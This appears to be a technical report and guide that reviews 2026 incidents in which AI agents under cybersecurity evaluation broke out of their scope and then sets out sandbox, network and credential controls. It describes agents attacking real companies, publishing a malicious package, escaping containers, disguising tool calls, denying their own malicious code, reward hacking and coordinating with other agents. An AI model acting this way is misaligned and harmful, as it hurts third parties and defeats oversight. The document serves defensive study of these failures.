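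The second account fits the sequence better, because the agents kept going after they had the flags. If it is right, checking beforehand that the tasks could be solved, or letting agents report that they were stuck, might have removed the reason for the attack, but hiding the answers more carefully would not have.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained tool calls that an agent had disguised as something else, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records. Anyone using such transcripts to reconstruct a run should still compare them with logs the agent can't reach.

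### Open networks at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. All involved an environment built by Irregular, which tests models for several developers. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

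Four of the six runs involved the older model Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop the attack. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

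In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get its code onto the fictional company's computers. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

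In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. Later it noticed that the application belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April, and nobody connected them with the tests until July. Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it initially reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic has since promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its testing partners.

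OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident involving its own models, which Irregular disclosed to it on 29 July. These models were also told that they had no internet access, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website through a basic weakness and used credentials it found there. Neither company identifies the site, so it isn't clear whether both incidents involved the same one. Irregular had found no damage beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. It paused the tests and added safeguards to the environment.

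Meta's case is less well documented. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after a testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the testing company as Irregular, which insisted that the incident was not a sandbox escape.

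Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available and that some models took offensive actions in the real world. But The Record notes that the company didn't say how many incidents occurred. The three developers' disclosures therefore give only a minimum count, and it isn't possible to calculate how often models tested at Irregular attacked outsiders.

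### AISI's runs with the internet on

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI evaluation acted against people and organisations on the open internet. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. Each agent ran in a virtual machine separate from AISI's other systems but had internet access so that it could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests.

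AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI's statement on third-party tests, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
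|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the 19 actions weren't independent. Most came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Some agents also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. This affected GPT-5.6 Sol's run, in which it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

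In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. When the project's maintainers didn't accept the change, the agent invented people to vouch for it and sent the maintainers messages. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

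A maintainer refused the change. AISI says that the attacks failed, sometimes narrowly, and that it has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, adds that a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code ran it in their own sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. The attack had got past AISI's controls, and this person's caution contained it.

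AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents had been acting outside their scope for up to three days because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It now requires a reason for every decision to grant internet access and is adding finer network controls and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

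Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge within its scope. This resembles the unsolved tasks at OpenAI, but AISI cautions that the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. It is also uncertain how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

### What explains the incidents

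Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to a failure of the test setup and its operation than to a failure of the model's alignment. This explains the Irregular cases well as a whole, because the models had false information about where they were, and no outsider would have suffered if the network had been closed. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company while the newest model stopped after a similar discovery. Anthropic sees this difference as a possible sign of progress, but three incidents in different scenarios are too few to establish it.

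Infrastructure error explains less of what happened at OpenAI. Its agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so OpenAI could hardly have patched them in advance. But OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated runs to a shared service with internet access, and it kept using that service after agents had abused it. At AISI, the network worked as configured. Willison found the outcome unsurprising because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers.

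The infrastructure explains which systems the agents could reach, but a fault in how the models pursue their tasks better explains why the agents attacked them. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits because the genie in the stories grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

OpenAI traces part of this fault to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs on it. The agent instead found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original program and received a reward for a correct answer. That reward made similar cheating more likely. In its review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal research model.

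Ignorance does not fully excuse these agents' actions. One OpenAI agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover damage to Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI lists this readiness to adopt other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. However, the online edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part.

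Even so, instructions seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran in the Codex harness, whose instructions tell them to stay within bounds. The test is OpenAI's own and the results are preliminary, so they don't show that better instructions would have prevented the attack, but they suggest that the behaviour is not a fixed property of the model.

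Organisational failure, rather than the network or the models' behaviour, best explains why the incidents went on for so long. OpenAI had signs of trouble from late May, and its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. In the Irregular case, each company relied on an assumption about the network that neither had checked. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. In all three cases, the operators could have acted without knowing the models' motives.

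It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. One reader of the online edition called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board gets after an accident.

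METR wants more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. Until someone does this work, OpenAI's account of the training is plausible but not independently confirmed.

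### The network and the wall around the sandbox

Most of these failures came from what the agents could reach over the network and what they were allowed to do there, not from the barrier between sandbox and host. The main evidence against this is the OpenAI case, in which that barrier also failed.

| Case | Route to outside systems | Barrier between sandbox and host |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 to 13 July | Through the package proxy | Two agents gained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox |
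| OpenAI, 19 July | Mainly an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Agents got out of a container that ran Artifactory and gained root on its host |
| Irregular | Through an internet connection left open by mistake | No reported break |
| AISI | Through an internet connection that AISI provided | No agent tried to break out |

A stronger sandbox at OpenAI would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because the Artifactory proxy would still have been there. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, a day before any of them gained root on the surrounding virtual machine, so they didn't need root to get online. When one of the agents that did gain root tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only by going through Artifactory.

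Agents needed even less access to post on the message board. Wijk and colleagues point out that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough.

Permissions also determined how much damage the agents could do once they were online. At Hugging Face, they used exposed logins to reach more powerful credentials. At OpenAI on 19 July, they found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the Artifactory cache, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The earlier attack had ended six days before, but a different model in a different run could still use the keys.

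The events of 19 July are also the best argument for a strong barrier. The agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to get from a container to its host, and then moved through OpenAI's research systems. The container belonged to the package service, not to an agent's own sandbox, so putting only the agents in microVMs would still have left an operator exposed. Any service that agents can attack also needs its own isolation.

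Public reports may also exaggerate the importance of the network. An agent that attacks another company leaves evidence that its operator can't easily keep private, but one that only breaks into its own host may never be reported publicly. These incidents are therefore good evidence that open or indirect network access puts outsiders at risk, but they are much weaker evidence of how often agents get through the barrier to the host.

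## Restricting networks, software packages and credentials

To prevent incidents like those of summer 2026, a builder has to limit which machines the agent can contact, how it gets its software and which secrets it can read. The builder has to set most of these limits before the run, because an agent that works for 15 hours has time to find whatever the builder overlooked.

### Three network layouts

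An agent that reverse-engineers a program or fuzzes a library can work without network access. An exercise with several machines, such as a simulated company, needs an isolated network. Only a test of a real system needs outside access, and that access should reach only the systems the owner has agreed to have tested.

| | No network | Closed range | Authorised live target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable work | Reverse engineering, fuzzing, testing a flaw in a local program | Network attacks and web testing on practice machines | Penetration tests for a client |
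| Permitted connections | None | Between the machines of one run | To listed addresses and ports, during agreed hours |
| What enforces the rule | The container software or hypervisor, which provides no network connection | The virtual network, plus a firewall on the host | A gateway machine outside the agent's control, plus the cloud or office firewall |
| Name lookup | A local file, if any | A server that knows only the range's own names | A fixed list of the client's names and addresses |
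| Cloud metadata address | Out of reach | Blocked on the host | Blocked on the host and the gateway |
| Route to the model | Through the harness | Through the harness | Through the harness, never through the gateway |

The strictest layout is also the easiest to get right because it needs no firewall rules. METR explains that Docker's "none" setting removes the container's network interface. The other two layouts depend on rules, which vary between platforms. METR's Kubernetes platform always blocks connections to the surrounding cloud network and between runs, but METR warns that these guarantees don't apply to Docker, Amazon's virtual machines or Modal.

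Network rules should be enforced on a machine the agent doesn't control, because security work often requires administrator rights inside the sandbox, and an administrator can switch off a firewall there. OpenAI now plans one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer around the whole cluster. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

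For Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all traffic in both directions and then allowing individual connections. Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples*, documentation for a Kubernetes networking system, describes rules that identify machines by label or by address. A label rule can cover every machine labelled "target", whatever its address, which suits a range whose machines get new addresses for each run. A client's server has no such label, so a rule for a live target has to give its address.

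Name lookup, which turns a name like "target" into an address, needs its own restrictions. In the Irregular tests, a fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the agents attacked that website. In a closed range with its own lookup server, the name could only have led to a practice machine. Names ending in ".test" are even safer, because the internet's naming rules reserve that ending for testing, so nobody can register one.

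DNS lookups can also carry data out of the sandbox, because a query for an outside name normally reaches a server chosen by the name's owner, and the name itself can contain a short message. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets the agent connect to very few machines but look up any name. That may be acceptable for an operations agent, but a security-testing sandbox should resolve only the names on its list and refuse other queries without forwarding them.

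A program on a cloud machine can usually request details about the machine from a metadata service at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, and the response may include temporary credentials for the cloud account. The request never crosses the internet, so a rule that blocks internet access may not block it. On Amazon's cloud, the usual firewall settings don't apply to this address either. A builder should therefore give the machine no cloud permissions, switch off the metadata service if the provider allows it, and block the address on the host.

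If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no route to the model. An agent program that runs inside it, such as Claude Code, needs a route, which can be provided by a relay that forwards only requests for model output. Podala Narasimha points out that this route always lets data out, since everything in the agent's context goes to the model's provider. If the system being tested is confidential, the client has to agree to that beforehand.

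### The reach of an allowlisted service

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that people who write an allowlist should check what each destination can connect to, in addition to the usual check of what data could leave through it. A package proxy has its own flaws and network connections, and an agent that takes control of the proxy can use those connections, as OpenAI's agents did.

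Agents can also gain wider network access through a service without taking it over. In May, OpenAI gave some research sandboxes access to web content through a controlled cache. Agents used the cache to find six Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed publicly, then used them to create a repository. One agent then set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay web requests. OpenAI found no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion. But a website where anyone can store files or run programs is a poor choice for an allowlist, even if the agent only needs to read from it.

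Wildcards make such mistakes easy. An example in Docker's *Local policy*, a guide to its agent sandboxes, permits every address ending in ".pypi.org". That includes upload.pypi.org, where developers publish Python packages. Mythos 5 got its code onto 15 real systems by publishing a package. An agent would still need an account to publish, but allowing only the download addresses removes the problem.

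Docker can limit a network rule to a single sandbox, so a destination that one run needs can stay closed to the others. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* shows how to do this on Kubernetes, using two sandboxes with different identities. The first can copy code from GitHub, but the second can't until another policy allows it.

Neither rule distinguishes between reading from GitHub and posting to it, which matters because the most serious run at AISI involved a malicious contribution to a GitHub project. Docker notes that its filtering proxy checks which domain a program contacts but doesn't inspect the traffic. A proxy that permits only reading must decrypt and check each request. It is usually simpler to download the repository before the run and leave GitHub off the list.

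Docker's proxy also handles only web traffic and blocks all other connections to external services. This helps containment, but an agent can't scan a client's ports or test a mail server through it. A live network test needs a gateway that works with addresses and ports, like the one in the worked example below.

A builder reviewing an allowlist could note next to each entry what the service can contact, whether the agent can store anything there, and who else uses it. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet. By that standard, a shared package proxy with administrator pages and an open connection to the internet would be hard to justify.

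### Supplying software

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI explained that some of its workloads needed to install packages. Keirstead's objection is reasonable for a benchmark with fixed tasks, because the evaluator can use trial runs to see what agents try to install. An agent's needs are harder to predict when it is looking for new flaws in an unfamiliar program.

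| Method | What the agent can install | Added exposure during the run | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt image | Nothing beyond what the image contains | None | Fixed tasks and repeated runs |
| Frozen offline mirror | Anything in a collection copied beforehand | The mirror's own software, which has no route out | Long, open-ended work in a closed range |
| One-way import | Whatever a person approves and copies in | The imported file, and the request, which carries text to a person outside | Occasional gaps, or the riskiest models |
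| Live package proxy | Almost anything public | Everything the proxy can contact, and newly published malicious packages | Weak models, with a person watching |

With a prebuilt image, the builder installs everything before the run. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a collection of tasks for testing agents, uses a base image for the general environment and adds a second layer with the software for each task. The base can contain the usual compilers and scanners, so the builder maintains them in only one place.

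A frozen mirror is a fixed copy of a package collection. It gives the agent more freedom than an image because the agent can install a library that nobody expected it to need, but its packages become outdated. An old library is unlikely to matter in a closed range, but on a live test a hostile target could attack a known flaw in the agent's own tools.

In one-way import, the agent asks for a file, and a person downloads it elsewhere, checks it and copies it in. This works without a package service, but the agent may wait overnight for someone to read the request, and whoever reads it must treat it as untrusted text.

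If a live proxy is unavoidable, GitLab advises blocking every function that an ordinary download doesn't use, such as administration and login renewal, and letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves. Both measures help, but blocking functions depends on knowing which ones are dangerous, and OpenAI's fix of this kind lasted less than two days.

A mirror with no outbound route avoids this problem because taking it over gains the agent very little. The following procedure sets one up:

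1. On a connected machine that no agent uses, list the packages and versions and download them with everything they depend on. For Python, "pip download" with the option "--only-binary=:all:" fetches ready-built packages and so avoids running their build scripts.
2. Scan the files, and record a fingerprint of each one to detect later changes.
3. Copy the files and their index to a disk image, and make the image read-only.
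4. Attach the image to a small machine that runs a plain file server. Leave out logins, uploads, administration pages and any function that fetches missing packages from elsewhere.
5. Connect the server only to the network of one run, with no route to any other network. Set the host's firewall to refuse every connection that the server tries to start.
6. Point the agent's package tools at the server, so that a missing package produces a quick error instead of a long wait.
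7. Delete the server when the run ends. To add packages, build a new image on the connected machine instead of giving the old server a connection.

For Python packages alone, the builder can leave out the server. These lines in the earlier Compose file give the agent's container a read-only folder and tell Python's installer to look nowhere else:

```yaml
  default:
    volumes:
      - ./packages:/packages:ro
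    environment:
      PIP_NO_INDEX: "1"
      PIP_FIND_LINKS: /packages
```

The two environment settings only save the agent time. An agent could change them and try the public registry, so the network rules still have to block access to that registry.

### Credentials

Ideally, the sandbox contains no credentials. An agent that never sees a secret can't be tricked into leaking it, as Podala Narasimha puts it. Kubernetes places a login token for the cluster in each container by default, so the builder has to turn this off for sandboxes.

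If the agent needs a service that requires a key, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key. In an experiment described at the end of this section, AISI gave the agent a dummy key, which the proxy replaced with the real one. The agent can't copy the real key this way but can still use it through the proxy, so the proxy also needs limits on which requests it accepts and how much they may cost.

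Some credentials have to be inside the sandbox, such as a test account for a client's website. The client can create the account for a single run, accept it only from the tester's gateway and delete it afterwards, so that a stolen password would be useless to anyone else. For access to internal services, Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that expire soon and work with only one service. A one-hour token would need 15 renewals in a run of 15.4 hours, which is a good reason to let the harness or proxy renew it. Otherwise, people often put a long-lived key in the sandbox to avoid interrupted runs.

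Each run should have its own login. Many of OpenAI's runs shared a login for the package proxy, which made it harder to tell them apart in the logs and impossible to cancel one run's access without affecting the others. Limits on a login depend on the service that enforces them. A flaw in OpenAI's proxy let agents exchange their ordinary login for an administrator's. Blocking the renewal function at the network, as GitLab recommends, would have prevented that exchange even though the flaw was unknown.

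None of these rules covers credentials that an agent finds. OpenAI couldn't have set an expiry date on the Hugging Face logins that its agents found in July. To stop an agent from using credentials it finds, the network has to block the services that accept them.

### Keeping runs apart

*SeClaw* (2026), a framework that generates security tests for agents, starts every run in a fresh container, as Inspect does. But agents in two fresh containers can still exchange messages if both can write to the same service.

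OpenAI's investigation found that unauthorised communication between agents usually began by accident. One agent left a file in a shared service as a reminder to itself or to test the service, and others found it and inferred that other agents were present. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

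Blocking uploads isn't enough, because agents can leave messages in other places, as OpenAI's did in folder names. A builder has to look for anything that one run can change and another can observe, including comments on a practice website, error logs and cached downloads. By that test, even a caching proxy that refuses uploads is a shared writable service, because a download in one run leaves a copy that another run may be able to detect.

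Runs can share the files in a frozen package mirror because those files never change. A hundred runs can each have their own small server and read from the same read-only disk image, which keeps the cost down. Each run also needs its own copy of the practice targets.

Agents in separate runs may also be able to communicate through the model provider's service. Some providers let customers store files or conversations under an account, and runs that share a key might be able to read each other's. A relay that permits only text generation prevents this. If the evaluator wants to study cooperation, the harness can provide a messaging tool and record the messages.

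Keeping agents separate also makes their results better evidence of ability. If 12 agents solve a task but 11 of them read the first one's notes, the result is closer to a single success than to the strong evidence that 12 independent solutions would provide.

### From a scope in words to enforced rules

AISI named the permitted networks in its July prompt, but the open internet connection let some agents go beyond them. For a live target, a gateway should enforce the scope so that staying within it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

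Suppose a client authorises a test of two machines from 22:00 on 13 November 2026 until 04:00 the next day, in UTC:

- 203.0.113.10, a website: port 443, with at most 20 new connections a second
- 203.0.113.25, a login server: ports 22 and 8443, with at most 5 new connections a second

Both addresses come from a block reserved for examples. The following rules for nftables, a firewall built into Linux, run on a gateway between the agent and the internet. The agent's address is 10.20.0.5, and its traffic arrives through the network interface "agent0".

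```
table inet scope {
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority filter; policy drop;
    meta time < "2026-11-13 22:00:00" drop
    meta time >= "2026-11-14 04:00:00" drop
    iifname "agent0" ip saddr != 10.20.0.5 drop
    ct state established,related accept
    iifname "agent0" ip daddr 203.0.113.10 tcp dport 443 \
      ct state new limit rate 20/second accept
    iifname "agent0" ip daddr 203.0.113.25 tcp dport { 22, 8443 } \
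      ct state new limit rate 5/second accept
  }
}
```

The gateway applies the rules from top to bottom. "Policy drop" discards everything that no rule accepts, including all IPv6 traffic, which a firewall written only for IPv4 would miss. The two time rules come first so that the gateway also cuts connections still open at 04:00. The times are in the gateway's time zone, which should be UTC here. The next rule discards packets with a forged sender address. The "established" rule lets replies through, and the last two rules permit new connections to the two machines.

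These rules control only traffic that passes through the gateway. A separate set of rules has to stop the agent from connecting to the gateway itself. Tests that need the target to connect back to the agent also need their own rule. The firewall will block some hand-built packets because it doesn't recognise them as part of any connection, so an agent might wrongly conclude that the target ignores them.

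The rate limits are also less strict than they look. The login server's limit allows 108,000 connections in six hours, enough for a lot of password guesses. The website's limit counts connections, not requests, and an agent can send thousands of requests through a single connection. A client who wants to limit requests needs a web proxy that counts them in front of the site.

Hosting companies often run many customers' websites at one IP address, so gateway rules that allow traffic to the client's address would also permit attacks on the other customers' sites. The tester should check beforehand whether the address is shared and, if it is, use a proxy that also checks the website's name.

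A scope is hardest to enforce after a successful break-in. If the agent takes control of the website, it can reach any machine the website can, possibly including those on the client's internal network, while only the permitted connection to port 443 passes through the tester's gateway. The client can block connections from the web server to other machines during the test. Otherwise, the harness could require a person's approval before the agent runs any command on a captured machine. Prohibitions such as "don't delete customer records" can't be expressed as addresses and ports, so it is safer to test a copy of the website with invented data whenever the client can provide one.

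### Hostile text from a target

During a live test, the target's owner or an earlier intruder may have planted text to redirect the agent. Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that once such text succeeds, the attacker controls all of the agent's later actions. The paper reports no measured success rates and proposes a benchmark for future work. The assumption is still useful for design because a builder who adopts it has to consider what a hijacked agent could do under the existing rules.

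Under the two-address scope, a hijacked agent couldn't attack a third company, because the gateway would discard the traffic. It also couldn't reveal the model key, because it never had access to it. But it could send the target everything it had learned during the run, since the gateway permits that connection. It could also falsely report that the website has no weaknesses. Network rules can't prevent false reports, so someone has to check the findings, including the negative ones.

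Podala Narasimha also uses an observation popularised by Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage. A penetration test needs both the hostile input and the connection to the target, so the sensitive access has to be removed. The sandbox should therefore hold nothing from other clients and no notes from earlier tests.

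A stronger defence uses one agent to read the untrusted material and return only data, and another to plan without seeing the original text. This works well for summarising logs but is more awkward in security testing, where the first agent may leave out an important clue, such as an oddly worded error message. A partial version seems more practical, in which the planner receives scan results as port and version numbers, and only the first agent, which has no privileges, reads whole web pages.

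Filters can remove suspicious markup, limit the length of a response and label it as quoted material. Podala Narasimha regards these measures as good practice that reduces the problem without solving it. Filtering is harder in security testing because a page may contain attack code for legitimate reasons, and filtering it out would also remove evidence.

Hostile text can also come from other agents. Hexnode, a maker of device-management software, reports that the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test hid instructions for other models in its attempt on the GitHub project. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as those on the message board. This may make hijacking rarer, but the network rules have to work when the training fails.

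### What the sandbox reveals about its operator

A hijacked agent can reveal the tester's identity to the target if the sandbox contains that information. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI put it in a sandbox whose only network access was to internal model proxies, and asked it to find out as much as it could about its situation. The agent identified AISI and the cloud provider, inferred an employee's full name, worked out how AISI routed its requests to models, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

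The agent found this information without escaping from the container or exploiting a software flaw, according to Pignati (2026), in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, an article for the security company NeuralTrust. The information was in ordinary settings and replies that the sandbox made available. AISI had told the agent to look for it, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but does not measure how often agents look unprompted.

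| Trace | What it revealed | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names in network settings and security certificates | The organisation | Use generic internal names, and make a proxy the only way out |
| A username in the name-lookup settings | The operator | Name each run with a random number |
| Hardware identifiers and version numbers | The cloud provider and type of machine | Present generic hardware where the sandbox allows it |
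| The agent's own configuration files | The route to the models and how the agent logs in | Use dummy keys and addresses, or run the harness outside |
| A list of more than a thousand specially trained models | Research topics and their order | Let the proxy accept only requests to generate text |

The clean-up steps in the table combine AISI's countermeasures, as AISI and Pignati describe them, with others that follow from the findings. AISI made the sandbox stricter after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Random names are still worthwhile because they take almost no effort and protect staff. Disguising the hardware is much harder, and a builder may reasonably decide to let a target or an agent learn the cloud provider's name.

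Removing traces does less to make a test valid. The OpenClaw agent inferred that it was in an evaluation, and an agent that knows this may behave differently or deliberately do badly. AISI points out that a suspiciously empty environment can also suggest a test. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares agents to malware that behaves well when it detects a laboratory. It recommends running the same tasks in several versions of the environment, with different tools, logging and response times. If the agent's behaviour changes between versions, the evaluator knows that the results depend on the setting, whether or not the agent recognised the test.

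## Testing the environment, watching the runs and stopping them

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July 2026, but its agents still escaped through the package service. Tests only find flaws that someone thought to look for. Builders therefore have to repeat the tests as the environment changes, watch the agents' runs even when every test has passed, and have a reliable way to stop a run.

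### Checks before the first prompt

The evaluator should first confirm that each task can be solved with the tools supplied. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular date and hour. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, took full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task in a large training run can be solved as intended.

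An evaluator with a few dozen tasks can have each task's author write a reference solution, a script that solves the task by the intended route using the agent's own tools and user account. The harness reruns the script whenever the image, the tools or the network changes, and drops the task if the script fails. Some tasks have no known solution because the test is whether a model can find one. These tasks need a label, tighter limits on time and reasoning, and closer monitoring than the rest.

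Next come the network rules. This script runs inside the sandbox of a closed range, and the addresses should be replaced with the builder's own:

```python
import socket, sys

MUST_OPEN = [("target", 80)]
MUST_FAIL = [("1.1.1.1", 443),         # a public server
             ("169.254.169.254", 80),  # cloud metadata
             ("10.20.0.1", 22)]        # the gateway itself

def opens(host, port):
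    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=3).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def resolves(name):
    try:
        socket.gethostbyname(name)
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

faults = [a for a in MUST_OPEN if not opens(*a)]
faults += [a for a in MUST_FAIL if opens(*a)]
faults += [n for n in ["example.com"] if resolves(n)]
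print("do not start" if faults else "pass", faults)
sys.exit(1 if faults else 0)
```

Each forbidden address must belong to a machine that would answer if the connection were open. Otherwise the check passes even if the firewall blocks nothing. The script tests name lookup separately because a firewall can block every connection and still let lookups through. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI used weak filtering of name lookups to consult an outside chatbot.

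The evaluator also has to check whether the agent can get the answer without solving the task. Searching the agent's files for the flag's text finds stray copies, but not a flag that the agent can calculate. According to OpenAI, agents on ExploitGym could easily work out the flag from the benchmark's public code. The harness can prevent this by generating a random flag for each run and placing it only on the target. The evaluator also has to search the project's version history, which may include later code that fixes the flaw the agent has to find. OpenAI found that most cheating in its training runs relied on public websites or version history.

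These checks are useful only if a failure blocks the run. The harness should run them in every new sandbox and send the model its first prompt only after they pass, treating a missing result as a failure. The script's attempts at forbidden connections can also test the logging. If they don't appear in the gateway's log within a few seconds, the logging is broken and the run shouldn't start.

OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed such a script in July, because the agents' direct connections were blocked and their route out led through a permitted service. Finding indirect routes takes someone who is trying to get out. In October 2026, three US agencies published a guide to incidents in the training and testing of AI agents: NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*,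 they recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but that AI systems do so only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. The attack therefore needs an outer barrier that isn't being tested.

The results of one such exercise soon go out of date. OpenAI observes that gaps often appear when several unrelated changes, each harmless alone, combine over days or weeks. It is developing tools that use its own models to repeat the attacks regularly.

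### A way to report a broken task

An agent that can't solve its task needs an alternative to trying again. The harness can include a tool, perhaps called report_problem(), that takes a short explanation, ends the run and shows the explanation to a person. The prompt should say that using the tool is acceptable and that nobody expects a solution to every task.

If an agent's report that a task can't be solved counts as a failure, the agent still has a reason to look for forbidden routes. But if such reports count as successes, a model could report every difficult task and appear very capable. The evaluator therefore checks each report by running the reference solution. If the solution still works, the report was wrong and the attempt counts as unsolved. Otherwise, the evaluator removes the task from the results for every model.

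OpenAI is taking a similar approach in training, with graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Training should make agents more willing to use such a tool, but it is uncertain how well the habit will hold in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on, and that training on this weakness helped. A harness could also remind the agent every few hours of the scope and the option to stop.

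### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator completes 122 runs, as many as AISI did in July, and no agent crosses a boundary. If every run has the same chance *p* of a crossing and no run affects another, the chance that *n* runs all stay clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^122 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/122) ≈ 0.024

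If the true rate were 2.4%, or about one run in 41, an evaluator would see 122 clean runs one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit on the rate and is easier to remember.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least one crossing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
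| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

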